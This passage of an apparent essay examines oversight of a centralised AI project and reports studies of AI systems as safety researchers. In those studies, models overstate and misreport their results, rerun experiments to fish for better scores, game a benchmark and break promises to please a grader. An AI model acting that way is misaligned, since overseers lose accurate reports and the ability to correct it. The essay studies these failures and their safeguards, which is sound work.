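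The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, which could let the project pause for safety work at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise too, bureaucracy could slow the American project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause. The imaginary ruler has no foreign rivals and wouldn't have these problems, so the case for central control is stronger for that ruler than for any real government.

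One project might also be easier to guard. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A single project with a 10% risk would be safer, but it would also be a more tempting target, and the advantage would disappear if that raised its risk to 27%. Forethought doesn't know which effect would be larger.

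Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and somebody inside could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The designers could add checks, such as limits on the project's political activity. But the people in charge could drop a check that exists only as policy, whereas a company can't stop competing and survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, and more firmly that nobody should be very confident it would be good.

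### Internal critics and who could overrule them

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a central project less dangerous if a government starts one, but takes no position on whether to centralise. Several of the proposed safeguards would create critics inside the project.

The simplest safeguard is to give each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody knows yet which will work. The project's leaders could overrule a team by cutting its budget, but even a ruler unchecked by courts or a legislature would have good reason to keep several teams, since a failed approach would then waste only one team's time. This safeguard would probably survive best, but it would produce the least criticism. Tamm's group checked Zeldovich's calculations, but teams working on different methods have no need to contradict each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let teams merge to pursue a promising direction,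 and people would tend to see a ruler's favourite theory as promising.

A dissent channel lets employees tell their leaders that a policy is wrong, but in many agencies the leaders have little obligation to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel in which complaints must be resolved, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A researcher who thought a safety test was worthless could object anonymously through a surrogate. Three technical experts, ideally from outside the researcher's chain of command, would consider the objection, and the researcher could appeal against their decision. Such a channel might at least have kept the Kurchatov Institute's warning about the RBMK's control rods under consideration.

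The project's leaders could still ignore the panel. An American researcher could go to Congress, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes strengthening the law on whistleblowers. The law now requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for AI. Under an unchecked ruler, the critic's only protection would be anonymity. But if six people had worked on the disputed test, an official who wanted to punish the critic could remove all six. The channel might still work for complaints on which the ruler had no opinion, and these could well be the majority.

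The board is the safeguard meant to constrain the project's leaders. An act of Congress would give its members, who would be civilian technical experts, the power to approve or forbid large training runs and particular uses of the resulting models. The technical teams would have to present a safety case at several checkpoints, such as before the project used a new model for its own research, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but only the board could make the final decision on whether to resume it. This would make the board stronger than the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, which can require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations but not to accept them.

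Congress could overrule the board by changing the law, and a president could influence it through appointments, which the Senate would have to confirm if the board followed existing models. An unchecked ruler could control the board through appointments alone. If the board had five members and needed four votes to proceed, two sceptics could stop a training run, but a ruler who could dismiss members would have to replace only one of them. The supermajority rule therefore makes the board hard to persuade but does very little to protect it against dismissals. SUBSAFE's divided authority has lasted in a Navy that answers to Congress, so it is weak evidence of how a board would fare without that oversight.

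Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules, and would try to break the project's own alignment methods. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for this. American inspectors general can subpoena information, and the defence department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, with a public version released within 60 days. Under an unchecked ruler, the auditors would report to the ruler alone. A suspicious ruler would probably keep them, because they could catch an institute that was deceiving its superior. But they could hardly object to the ruler's own orders, such as a deadline that left no time for tests.

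A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to have its own staff, because people who decide whether to go ahead can let their hopes affect the estimate. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council also recommended a clear distinction between assessing and managing risks, but it did not recommend separate staffs, because they might communicate less.

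If a project passes four checkpoints for each of five models, and each checkpoint carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the leaders disregarded this number and overruled the team, experience would probably not prove them wrong. The project would get through all 20 checkpoints 82% of the time with a 1% risk per checkpoint, and 98% of the time with a 0.1% risk, so a clean record would be weak evidence for either estimate. A ruler could judge the team only by how reasonable its numbers seemed, as in the yes-men model.

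Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a project that followed these rules would often have to stop, because nobody can yet write a sound safety case for a system much more capable than today's. A ruler who sincerely wanted a safe system might accept the delays and obey the board for years, but the board would depend on the ruler's patience.

### AI systems as researchers

A ruler who found human critics troublesome could order AI systems to do safety research instead. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the board to approve a plan for such research, with limits on the systems' authority and on how much they could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. The same number of reviewers could check only one result in 30 as carefully as before.

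An experiment by Epoch AI illustrates why somebody has to do this checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training and for parts that fell outside the task.

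Both models' write-ups overstated their results and how new their methods were. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments to get better scores, although their transcripts showed that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, so a reader who sees only that run will think the method works. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. Most statements in the write-ups were not directly false, which would make the deception harder for a superior to notice.

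Other AI systems have failed at research more honestly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers. One question, about how to control a language model's persona, is close to alignment research. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and more for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

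Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs and code. The AI researchers even gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results. Their weakness was judgement. They dropped good ideas after small, unconvincing tests and then presented the failures as findings. One of the original authors objected to the "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no useful signal existed. This habit would be especially harmful in safety research, which often has to show that a danger is absent.

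The model also had other AI systems review its drafts. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the model mostly responded by adding caveats, and it gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewer. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the human graders knew that an AI had written them. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

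The models in Epoch AI's experiment may have exaggerated more because they had a number to raise. This is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed in other ways. Exaggeration and invention are not new problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks.

### Pleasing the grader

Even without career incentives, an AI system can learn to please its superior. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever produced high scores. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is to please the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

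Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

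| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour depended almost five times as much on what it believed about the grader as the earlier version's did. Across a separate set of 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. OpenAI had not given these versions safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that customers used. Some models also recognised such a comparison as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

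The 9% figure may give a ruler reason to try rewarding honesty, because the later model mostly kept its promise when it expected honesty to be rewarded. But a grader can reward only what it recognises as honest. If the grader can't follow the research, the model may learn to say what sounds honest to the grader.

### The case for AI researchers

AI researchers would still have advantages over people who work for a frightening superior. They have no families or pensions to lose. A manager can also start them fresh, without telling them what the leader hopes to hear. That would be difficult in an institute where everyone knows the leader's speeches.

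The method of Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to test for flattery. Unlike a human adviser, an AI researcher can be copied, so a manager could train two copies to hold opposite beliefs about which answer the leader wants, then give both the same evidence. Any consistent difference between their reports would show how far the leader's supposed wishes had influenced them.

A manager could also set AI systems against each other, rewarding some for showing that a model is safe and others for finding faults. This would be cheap, and the teams would not feud as Korolev and Glushko did. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws, two independent reviewers would both miss only 4%. But if half of the missed flaws are of a kind the model never notices, two copies will both miss about 11%, and a thousand copies will still miss 10%. Models from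 different developers would share fewer blind spots, but a single central project might not have other developers' models.

The strongest reason for optimism is the speed of progress. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites METR's estimates of how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling roughly every four or five months. Companies have already released stronger models than the ones that failed in the two experiments. Owen and Bye got a higher score with GPT-6 Astra, although it had probably seen the human method in training and based its own on it without saying so. In an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than other models at speeding up the training of a small language model, though none of the models invented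 a fundamentally new method.

AI systems have also done alignment research on a problem with a clear score. Tokenfeed's *claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* summarises an Anthropic experiment in which a score of 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant that a method had unlocked a model's full potential. Human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and a team of Claude models reached 0.97 after five more days. The Claude models also tried repeatedly to game the score. The gain vanished when Anthropic tried their best method outside the experiment's conditions, on a production model.

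### When the trainer is also the judge

Better models may soon overcome the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found, but they may not stop pleasing the grader, since that tendency grew as o3's training continued. If a ruler's institute trained the AI researchers and also graded their reports, more capable researchers would be better at both finding the truth and predicting what the institute would accept. Both skills lead to the same report when the institute can check the answer, but when it can't, training rewards researchers for predicting what it would accept.

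Human researchers bring standards that their superior didn't give them. Tamm had learned physics long before he worked on Beria's bomb, and Beria could threaten physicists but not retrain them until they agreed with him. AI systems learn from much human writing, including good science, so their standards don't come entirely from one institute either. But the institute can keep adjusting a system until it stops giving unwelcome answers, and may sincerely regard this as correcting the system's mistakes.

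People can also tell outsiders what they know. Scientists at the Idaho laboratory met a reporter at night, and an anonymous accuser exposed the Hanxin chip. An institute would probably train its AI researchers never to do this. It would have a respectable reason, because a system that leaks secrets whenever it disagrees with its superiors is hard to control. But the more obedient it made them, the less likely they would be to reveal that its safety research was bad.

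Even a ruler who wanted honest criticism would have trouble getting it from AI researchers. If they had learned to please their grader, the ruler would be relying on them to report that same flaw in AI systems. More reassuring reports from copies of the same model would not solve this, because the copies would share the flaw.

It would help if a separate body, with its own staff and models, judged the AI researchers. It could plant flaws for them to find, keep the answers secret from their trainers, and check whether their methods worked on models they had never seen. The ruler could create this body by decree, but would still have authority over both the trainers and the judges, and could dismiss the judges for an unwelcome result. To keep a dismissal from suppressing the result, people outside the ruler's control would need enough access to the models to repeat the tests, and the freedom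 to publish their findings.
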